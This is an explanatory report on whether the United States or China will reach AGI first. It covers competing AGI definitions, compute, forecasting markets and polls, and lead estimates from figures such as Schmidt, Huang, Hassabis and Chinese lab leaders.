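# Will the United States or China reach AGI first? Forecasts and the evidence behind them

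## What would it mean for a country to reach AGI first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, and many people who debate AI policy treat AGI as a race between the two countries. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that both sides saw the AI race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. Western experts generally put the leading American models about six months ahead of Chinese ones.

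Saying that a country reached AGI first requires a test for AGI and a rule for crediting a company's model to a country. People disagree about both.

### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). He meant systems that rival the human brain and can do almost any task that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which grades a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

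Other organisations prefer a single threshold. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychologists' tests of people. It divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, mathematics and memory, weights each at 10%, and defines AGI as a score of 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

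With a profile that uneven, which country reaches AGI first can depend on whether strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that it does not, and that AGI requires adequate performance in every essential ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American model scores 100% in nine domains and 10% in long-term memory, while a Chinese model scores 85% in all ten. The American model averages 91% and the Chinese model 85%. The United States is first if AGI requires an average of 90%, but China is first if it requires at least 80% in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a total of 100%, which leaves no room for a weak domain but also puts AGI later than a looser test would.

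Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it requires physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch. Ånestrand, who surveyed AGI forecasts on the online forum LessWrong, lists robotics among the tests that forecasting questions use. A robotics requirement would probably help China. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the country has a sizable advantage in physical uses of AI because its manufacturers can make the hardware cheaply and in large numbers.

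The first country to reach AGI could also be defined as the first whose government announces it, without any technical test. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, in *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* (2025), asked forecasters whether any government would claim that its own country had achieved AGI by the end of July 2026. The claim counted only if an official used the term itself, and experts did not have to agree with it.

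The choice of test for AGI can matter more than the present gap between the two countries. On Metaculus, which pools volunteers' forecasts, the 2026 estimate was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for an AI that passes a stricter test. A country that passed the weaker test six months before the other could lose that lead in the three years or so before the stricter one.

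Nobody has the job of deciding whether a country has reached AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, points out that the Levels of AGI framework comes from a frontier laboratory with an interest in how its own systems are graded. The framework has no outside verification or appeal procedure. Two countries could therefore both claim to be first, each citing a respectable definition.

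### How developers build models, and what they need

These models are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

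Both training and running take compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the example of Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Working from the chips instead (hours of use, multiplied by speed and by the share of that speed put to good use) gives 7.7 × 10²³. The two methods agree fairly well here because Meta published the details. Epoch AI has a figure for training compute for only 38% of the 3,731 models in the database.

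Analysts compare the total computing power of companies or countries by converting different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Brookings describes several methods that Chinese companies use to raise it. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some parts of its network for each piece of text. Sparse attention lets a model compare each word with a selection of the earlier words instead of all of them. Quantisation saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

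Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A hypothetical developer with 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 1 has the same effective compute as one with 4 units and an efficiency of 2.5. A country short of chips can therefore stay close while its methods are better. It loses that advantage once the other country copies those methods, which is easy when they are published.

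Developers also differ in whether they release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The leading American companies keep the weights of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini private, while many Chinese companies publish theirs, as *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* explains. Chinese developers can be just as secretive about their training data, so outsiders can use and modify these models without being able to rebuild them from scratch. If the first AGI were an open-weight model, the other country could be running it within days, although it would still have come second in building one.

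### The developers, and how to credit a model to a country

The main American developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon also have laboratories but matter more as suppliers of compute. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and ByteDance (the Doubao assistant) among China's most notable developers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi, StepFun and the food-delivery company Meituan also build large models. Meituan says it trained one with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made chips, Fortune (2026) reported.

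All of these are companies, so a national "win" depends on how companies are assigned to countries. Epoch AI's count of large models uses the developer's headquarters and labels joint work by developers from different countries "Multinational". Epoch acknowledges that this may understate the role of countries that have produced few large models. The RAND Forecasting Initiative used a looser rule, accepting any organisation "based in or affiliated with" the country making the claim. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner, so under that rule both a British and an American minister could have claimed its model. In a prediction market listed by Orrery on whether a Chinese company's model will top a public ranking, ownership and ties to the Chinese technology industry count as well as headquarters.

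These rules can give very different answers for the same company, as the start-up Manus shows. Its founders launched an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, from China in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that they had built it on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Two months later the founders moved to Singapore, and the company began to describe itself as headquartered there, according to The Information. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* noted that the Chinese government could still block the deal. Manus was never a contender for AGI, but a frontier laboratory could also move or be sold, and which country it counted towards would then depend on the date.

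Staff and investors cross borders too. The United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017. In January 2026, the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong, where foreigners can buy them.

A company's chips don't have to be in its home country either. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China but, according to Epoch AI, generally permit such rentals, with some limits on the customer and the use. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) therefore separates where a firm has its headquarters from where production takes place. It links companies headquartered in Switzerland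 to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. It adds that neither connection proves government control. An American or Chinese company could reach AGI without its government having any say over the model.

This report calls a model American if its developer is headquartered in the United States and Chinese if its developer is headquartered in China, because headquarters is still the simplest rule to apply.

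### Four kinds of lead

A lead is the time between one country reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it, usually measured in months. The same gap in test scores can mean a longer or shorter lead, depending on how fast the models improve. In a hypothetical example, a 12-point gap is a lead of six months if both countries' models gain 2 points a month, but three months if they gain 4.

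Most published comparisons cover released models, because outsiders can test them. But which country reaches AGI first may depend on unreleased models, which companies use internally for weeks or months before releasing them and may never release at all. A company could pass any of the tests above without telling anyone.

A country that leads in **compute** has more of the means to build AGI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Those shares are based on where the chips are located, and shares based on who owns or uses them would be different. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that most AI compute probably does not go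 to frontier AI. A large national stock of compute is therefore an advantage only to the extent that a leading developer can get access to it.

The remaining kind is **use across the economy**. The Next Web (2026) reported that the United States ranks 24th in the world in the share of its population using generative AI, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore. Chinese models do well on a narrower measure, popularity with software developers. At one point in July 2026 they held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, according to Fortune. Brookings argues that Chinese companies care more about efficiency, adoption and robotics than about AGI as a turning point, though it names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. If so, the two countries are partly competing for different things.

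An invented case shows how the four can come apart:

| Kind of lead | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Releases a model in March | Matches it in September | A, by six months |
| Unreleased models | Reaches a higher level internally in December | Reached that level internally in October | B, by two months |
| Compute | 5 million H100-equivalents | 1 million | A, five to one |
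| Use across the economy | 30% of firms use AI every week | 60% do | B, two to one |

A newspaper comparing the released models would report that country A was winning. But if the level country B reached in October was AGI, B had already won. A's larger stock of chips might still let it overtake B the following year, and B's firms might be earning more from AI throughout.

### Being first, the size of the lead and lasting dominance

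People often confuse three forecasts: which country will reach AGI first, how long its lead will be, and whether being first will bring lasting dominance. This report covers the first two. Dominance is a separate question because it also depends on how the leader uses its lead and how the other country responds.

A forecast of which country will reach AGI first is of little use without an estimate of how far ahead it will be. For example, a two-month American lead would be very different from a three-year one, even if a forecast gave each an 80% chance. Some forecasting questions don't distinguish between the countries at all. The title of a market reproduced by Mantic is about whether China or the United States will announce AGI first, but the market pays out as "yes" if either country announces it by the end of 2030, so a high price isn't evidence for either side.

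Forecasters distinguish between reaching AGI first and dominating afterward, at least for companies. In questions listed on Metaculus' page for *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, forecasters give Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI a combined chance of about 81% of developing AGI first, and put the chance that an AI company dominates the economy five years after AGI at 5%. Another Metaculus estimate suggests that a short lead might not last. Forecasters expected about 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, with a range from 8 months to almost ten years. On that timetable, a country six months behind would have weak AGI before the leader had superintelligent AI.

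## What do forecasting platforms and surveys say?

No large forecasting platform appears to have a popular question on whether the United States or China will reach AGI first. Forecasts on the most similar questions favour the United States, and those about developers mostly give American companies about an 80% chance. But each forecast comes from fewer than a hundred people, and the newest are from November 2025.

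On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have predicted when the first general AI will arrive, but only 98 have predicted who will develop it, and the options there are companies rather than countries. Kalshi and Polymarket, the best-known real-money prediction markets, don't seem to have a contract on the winning country either. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether these big markets have the right questions. As an example of a question that matters, he gave whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race.

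### Forecasts of who will be first

The most direct forecast comes from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In November 2024, traders in the market *What will be true about the first AGI* put the chance that a US company would develop the first publicly available AGI at 89%. They put the chance for a Chinese company at 34% and for an EU company at 32%. The three figures add up to 155% because traders bet on each statement separately and more than one can come true, for instance if an American and a Chinese company build a model together.

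Joint projects can hardly explain that much overlap. More likely, few of the 28 traders bothered to correct the lower prices. Six other statements in the same market, including one that a Figure humanoid robot will use the first AGI, stood at exactly 50%, which suggests almost no one had traded them.

The 89% is also out of date, since it comes from before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It also depends on an unusual test, which requires the AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, and to be available to ordinary people in at least three countries. If an American laboratory built AGI first but kept it private, a Chinese company that released its own model sooner would therefore count as first.

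In a second market, Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, the options are developers. In November 2025 its 60 traders gave OpenAI and Microsoft 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12%, Elon Musk's companies 10% and Meta 6%, a total of 81% for American-owned firms. A Chinese company would fall under "another specific company", at 10%, and a Chinese state project under governments, at 9%. The traders therefore gave China at most about 20%, and probably much less, because those two options also cover the US government and every other company.

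The total for the American firms had barely changed since April 2025, when it was 80% on Manifold. Traders had shifted their bets among them, with Anthropic falling from 16% to 12% and Meta rising from 1% to 6%.

Metaculus users gave a similar answer. In August 2025, 61 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, a total of 74%. The other 26% is shared among all other developers, including Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. Elsewhere, Metaculus has shown a combined figure of about 81% for the same three companies.

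The American advantage is smaller in a market about economic growth. Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* is a bet on which country's economy will first grow at more than 30% a year because of AI. In November 2025 its 24 traders gave the United States 38% and China 22%. The economy has to grow at that rate for only one quarter, or about 7% in three months, and the market's creator decides whether AI caused the growth. A country could reach that rate by using AGI that another country had built, so the market isn't a forecast of who builds AGI first.

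| Forecast | Date | People | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: first AGI open to the public | November 2024 | 28 | 89% | 34% |
| Manifold: first to reveal human-level AGI | April 2025 | 51 | At least 80% | At most 20% |
| Metaculus: developer of the first AGI | August 2025 | 61 | At least 74% | At most 26% |
| Manifold: first to reveal human-level AGI | November 2025 | 60 | At least 81% | At most 20% |
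| Manifold: first AI-driven growth above 30% | November 2025 | 24 | 38% | 22% |

The limits in the middle three rows come from adding up the figures for the named American firms and treating everything else as possibly Chinese. Google DeepMind counts as American because its owner is American.

Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* doesn't belong in the table, because it pays out whichever of the two countries announces AGI. It stood at 60% in May 2026, up from 55% in December 2025. Only three people had traded it.

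Markets on which AI model is currently best are more active, but they don't measure who is likely to reach AGI first. Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* reports that in June 2026 Kalshi's traders put the chance of a Chinese model topping a public ranking before 2027 at 12%. A Chinese model could top that ranking for a week without its developer being close to AGI, and an American company could reach AGI with a model that never appears there.

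### Related forecasts

Several better-organised efforts have covered AGI without comparing the two countries. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, about twenty years later than the Metaculus date for general AI. An earlier LEAP survey dealt with security and geopolitics,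 so it is the most likely place to find a question on the United States and China.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about governments declaring AGI has the most careful rules of these. It would resolve "yes" if an American official announced that OpenAI had achieved AGI, or if a Chinese official announced the same of DeepSeek, but not if a French official said that the United States had achieved it. But a "yes" could have come from the United States, China or another country.

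Kalshi has a contract on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, Kalshi traders in June 2026 gave this a 64% chance before 2029 and a 73% chance before 2031. A company of any nationality would meet the rules by plainly saying it had achieved AGI, but not by describing its system as "AGI-level".

Some forecasters have tried to break the contest between the two countries into smaller questions that can be answered sooner. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University did this on a platform called Foretell, which it describes in *Future Indices*. Its staff started with long-term scenarios for US-China relations, listed near-term signs of each, and chose statistics to measure those signs. They then had a crowd forecast the statistics and compared the results with a projection of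 past trends. In CSET's preliminary findings, the two most likely scenarios both involved rising tension and more Pentagon spending on AI research. The RAND Forecasting Initiative later took a similar approach, forecasting which countries will lead in AI research, chips and talent.

Metaculus has similar questions, including a series of 45 called *AI in China*. In one forecast, 122 people expected the United States to have 64.4% of the world's AI computing performance at the start of 2028. That is a little below Epoch AI's estimate that the country has 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022. Metaculus questions that compare the two countries directly have drawn far fewer people. *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment* (will_aldred and elifland, 2023) attracted 14 forecasters. *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (Metaculus, 2025), which is about the size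 of the American lead on AI benchmarks at the start of 2027, attracted 11.

### How platforms produce a percentage

Metaculus generally reports a weighted median, in which recent forecasts count for more. Suppose three people forecast 60%, 80% and 90%. The ordinary median is 80%. If the person at 90% has just updated and their forecast counts three times as much as each of the others, the weighted median is 90%. This method keeps the combined forecast current only if people return to update their predictions.

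A prediction market's percentage is the price of a share that pays one dollar (or one unit of play money) if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The price depends on how much people are willing to stake as well as what they believe, so a single confident trader can set it in a small market.

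Expert panels usually average their members' estimates, so the result depends on who is on the panel. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop where six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. The overall average was 34%, with the forecasters averaging 28% and the policy specialists 40%. Discussion barely changed anyone's estimate, and the average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%.

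Some percentages from forecasting panels are predictions of how the panel will answer, not probabilities of an event. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected to a LEAP question in which panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each of the slow and fast scenarios for AI progress. A panellist almost certain that 30% would choose the slow scenario would give the same answer as one who thought this only slightly more likely than not. That 30% isn't the probability of slow progress, just as a predicted vote share of 55% isn't a candidate's probability of winning.

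### What distorts the numbers

Long waits for a payout discourage traders from correcting a bad price. Suppose a share in "United States first" costs 80 cents and pays a dollar at the end of 2035 if correct, and a trader is sure the true chance is 90%. The expected profit is 10 cents on 80, or 12.5%. Over nine years, that is about 1.3% a year, less than many savings accounts pay, so the trader will probably leave the price alone.

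Long waits for a payout also keep unlikely outcomes overpriced. In the market on AI-driven growth, which stays open until 2070, Switzerland was priced at 3%, the same as the whole European Union. Traders who bet against Switzerland until its price fell to 1% would tie up their money for decades to earn almost nothing.

Kalshi's prices for an AGI announcement have a similar oddity. The "before 2030" contract was seven points higher than the "before 2029" contract, but the contract for the year after was only two points higher still. If no company has announced AGI before the year in question, those prices imply a 19% chance of an announcement during 2029 and only a 7% chance during 2030. Traders probably pay less attention to the later contract, though they may expect a slowdown.

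Few of the participants are Chinese. Manifold and Metaculus are English-language sites, and LEAP weights its sample of the general public to match the US population. The American and British organisations Brookings, RAND and GovAI are among those with the most policy specialists on LEAP's panel. These forecasters may underrate China because they know less about unreleased Chinese models than about the plans of OpenAI or Anthropic. They could also overrate it if English-language news covers only the most impressive Chinese models. Without more forecasts from people who work in China, we can't reliably tell which error is larger.

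Vague rules add another source of error, because traders have to guess how someone will apply them. The Manifold market on a US or Chinese announcement accepts a claim from a government, a "major" research organisation or an "established" company, even if scientists reject it. The creator of the market on the first public AGI decides ambiguous cases, and has promised not to bet for that reason. Strict rules like RAND's remove most of this guesswork but can leave forecasters predicting something other than who reaches AGI first. RAND told its forecasters to consider a government's political incentives to claim AGI, which could lead a government to claim it without having it.

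Forecasts of government involvement depend on how it is defined. Manifold's traders gave governments a 9% chance of revealing AGI first, and the Metaculus forecast is an 11% chance that the developer will be part of a government project. The workshop's estimate is higher, at 34%, partly because it assumes that the AI comes from the United States. It also counts a private company as part of a government-led project if the government decides when training starts and stops and receives the finished model. A Chinese company under similar state direction could count as a company in one forecast and as a government in another.

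### What if neither country builds AGI?

A forecast that the United States will be first by 2035 combines two judgements: whether AGI will arrive by then, and who will build it if it does. The second can be worked out by dividing:

chance that the US is first, if AGI arrives by 2035 = chance that the US is first by 2035 ÷ chance that AGI arrives by 2035.

A hypothetical forecast might give a 40% chance that the United States reaches AGI first by 2035, a 10% chance that China does, and a 50% chance that nobody reaches it by then. If AGI does arrive by 2035, the chance that the United States got there first is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, and China's is 20%. Quoting only the 40% would make the United States look less likely than China to be first, though it is four times as likely.

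The calculation has to include the chance that a third country reaches AGI first. If that chance is 5% and the chance of no AGI falls to 45%, the American share of the remaining 55% is 40 ÷ 55, or about 73%.

The 80% applies only to the period as a whole. Suppose that 18 points of the United States' 40% and 2 points of China's 10% fall before 2030. The United States is then first in 90% of the cases where AGI arrives before 2030, but in 73% (22 out of 30) of those where it arrives between 2030 and 2035. Two forecasters who agree on each country's odds for every possible arrival year can still give different overall odds if one expects AGI sooner.

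The markets treat "no AGI" in different ways, so their prices aren't directly comparable. In its market on the first public AGI, Manifold cancels the bets on developers if nothing has passed the test by March 2050, so the 89% for a US company is conditional on AGI arriving by then. Traders put the chance of cancellation at 24%, which made the unconditional chance of an American AGI by that date about 68% (89% of 76%).

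If nobody has built human-level AGI by 2030, the market on it resolves to whoever has made the most progress. An American firm could therefore win the market in 2030 even if a Chinese firm goes on to build AGI first in 2033. The 81% for American firms is thus partly a forecast of who will be ahead at the end of 2029, and it probably overstates their chance of building AGI first if AGI comes later.

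The workshop's 34% is also conditional on the United States being the first to develop such an AI by 2035. If we use the invented 40% for the chance of that, the unconditional chance that a US government-led project would be first is 34% of 40%, or about 14%.

### What the public thinks

Public polls have far more respondents than these forecasts, and their results are much more favorable to China. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* that the polling firm Public First had surveyed 18,000 people in 15 countries, and most of them thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability. China did worse on trust. Americans are less convinced that China leads, but more than a third see it as the world leader in AI, according to a Pew Research Center survey covered by Seth (2026) in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI*.

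The two polls are good evidence of China's reputation but poor evidence about who will build AGI. Both were about the present, and most people have little reason to follow the test results that put American models ahead. "Leading in AI" may also make people think of robots, factories or cheap apps, where China is strong.

Other polls have measured how much Americans want to stay ahead. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, slightly under half of US adults called competing with China an "extremely" or "very" important aim for the government's AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a Politico poll a month earlier, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents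 were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

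## What do company leaders, researchers and think tanks estimate?

In 2026, most of the well-known people who estimated the American lead put it at about six months. In 2024, estimates of one to three years were common. Nearly all of these estimates describe the gap between current models, and few of the speakers predict how large that gap will be when someone builds AGI.

### Estimates from the United States and Britain

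Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, has revised his estimate several times. In May 2024 he put the United States two or three years ahead, which he called an eternity in his field. That December he told the broadcaster ABC that China had caught up over the previous six months. In May 2026 he said he had thought a year earlier that the gap was one to two years, but that the latest analysis put it at under six months, according to *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He repeated the figure of about six months in October, according to *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), from China Daily's Chinese edition, 中国日报. In his 2026 account the lead seems to have shrunk steadily, but he had already said in December 2024 that it was gone.

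Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, also put the US lead at "six months or so" in October 2026, and credited it largely to chips. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he estimated that China makes about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. On those figures, about nine-tenths of the computing power available to Chinese developers comes from chips that China didn't make. The 40% looks high next to Epoch AI's estimate that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, though Epoch's figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

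David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The White House later said that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, but he doubted that Chinese laboratories had shown they could make their own discoveries beyond the frontier. His test for AGI requires that kind of originality. As *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes it, an AI given only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 would have to work out the theories that Einstein published in 1905.

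Hassabis has also brought forward his date for AGI. He long said it was at least five to ten years away. By June 2026 his estimate was three to five years, and in October it was two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). An earlier date makes the same lag harder to close, because six months is a fifteenth of the wait if AGI is seven and a half years away but a fifth if it is two and a half years away.

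### Jensen Huang's changing answer

The most quoted prediction of a Chinese victory comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who told the Financial Times on 5 November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". He softened this later that day, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America", as Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported.

His reasons were mostly about government policy and had little to do with the quality of Chinese models. He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations", while Beijing was subsidising electricity for companies that ran Chinese alternatives to his chips. *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) reports that he also pointed to China's research talent and to the risk that a ban on selling it the best chips would spur Beijing to catch up.

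A month later Huang said that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in chip technology, but that China's energy capacity was growing "straight up" while America's stayed fairly flat (Fortune, 2025). He added that anybody who thought China couldn't manufacture was "missing a big idea".

By December 2026, Huang was no longer predicting a winner. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), a written statement to the Senate Banking Committee, he said that America "must win the global AI competition" and should always get the most advanced chips first, but he didn't estimate its current lead. "Nanoseconds" can't be converted into months either. Schmidt used the same word in May 2026 for a gap of just under six months.

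### Estimates from China

Leaders of Chinese AI companies have often been more cautious about China's chances than Huang was. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview that the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years by which people often said Chinese AI was behind. He thought China would always be a follower unless that changed. He also said Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute to get the same result, with a factor of two coming from weaker model design and training methods and another factor of two from getting less out of their data.

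Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese start-up 01.AI, argued in 2018 that China's data would help it catch up with the United States. In March 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he told Reuters that China had once been six to nine months behind in everything but was now probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas.

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), warned that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. He said that Chinese companies were doing well among open-weight models, but that American companies kept most of their models private.

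Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the same event that a Chinese company had a 20% chance of leading the world in AI in three to five years, and called even that estimate optimistic. He said American companies had perhaps ten to a hundred times as much compute and could spend much of it on research into next-generation models, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, thought the chance was fairly high because Chinese teams could quickly reproduce anything someone else discovered. That is a better argument for China staying close behind than for it taking the lead.

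Lin's 20% matches the highest probability that Manifold's traders gave China in November 2025, but he was talking about who will lead in AI, not who will build AGI first.

| Speaker | Date | How far China was behind |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | May 2024 | Two to three years |
| Schmidt | December 2024 | Caught up |
| Lee | March 2025 | About three months in some core technologies |
| Sacks | June 2025 | Three to six months |
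| Huang | November 2025 | "Nanoseconds" |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | A matter of months |
| Tang | January 2026 | No figure, but the gap may be widening |
| Schmidt | May 2026 | Under six months |
| Sullivan | October 2026 | About six months |
| Schmidt | October 2026 | About six months |

These estimates fell mostly between mid-2024 and early 2025 and have shown no clear trend since, although much of the news coverage in 2026 described a closing gap. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said that Chinese advances had left American AI policy at a crossroads. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The pressures on them included export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on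 the outputs of another).

China Daily, the Chinese government's English-language newspaper, reported in October that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by only about 3% in performance, the smallest gap on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). This doesn't contradict Sullivan or Schmidt, because a small gap in scores can still be a lead of several months.

### What think tanks conclude

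Think tanks mostly assess AI in general, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they measure. In June 2025, Harvard's Belfer Center ranked 25 countries in five technologies, including AI, and placed the United States first in all five. An index like this combines a country's resources, such as compute and skilled people, into one score, so it is a better measure of national strength than of how many months separate the best models.

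Lennart Heim, then at RAND, argued in May 2025 that Chinese models were closing the gap with American ones, but that America's real advantage was its total compute. A country with more compute can run many more copies of a model than a rival with an equally good one. On this view, China could match the United States on public rankings while remaining far behind in how much AI it could use.

Brookings attributes China's focus on goals other than the frontier to the constraints on its industry and the priorities of its government. In June 2026 it returned to the subject in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a discussion with the researchers Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman about why the two countries have chosen different strategies.

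The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that works on American technological competitiveness, sees a closer contest. Its president, Ylli Bajraktari, spoke alongside Sullivan at Harvard and agreed that the United States was still ahead on frontier models, but he called the race increasingly "neck and neck". His main worry was that China would build AI at home on a large scale and sell it cheaply around the world, as it had done with solar panels and drones. Schmidt used to chair the project and gave his May 2026 estimate at one of its events, so his view and Bajraktari's shouldn't count as independent opinions.

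None of these assessments gives a probability that either country will reach AGI first.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Huang has the most obvious interest, because Nvidia makes money by selling chips and wants to sell them in China. Nolan (2025) noted that Huang may have had a vested interest in predicting a Chinese win. A close race supports his case against new regulation and for chip exports. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race* reported that, a month before the prediction, he had argued that the United States could win if the world ran on Nvidia's systems. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reported that in September 2026 he called for AI to be developed "as fast as we can".

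US senators from both parties attacked Nvidia's China business at the December 2026 hearing. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang had assured people for years that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but he showed none of that certainty when lawmakers questioned him that week, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. His past statements about smuggling are a reason to be cautious about his other claims on China, though they don't show that his view of the race was insincere.

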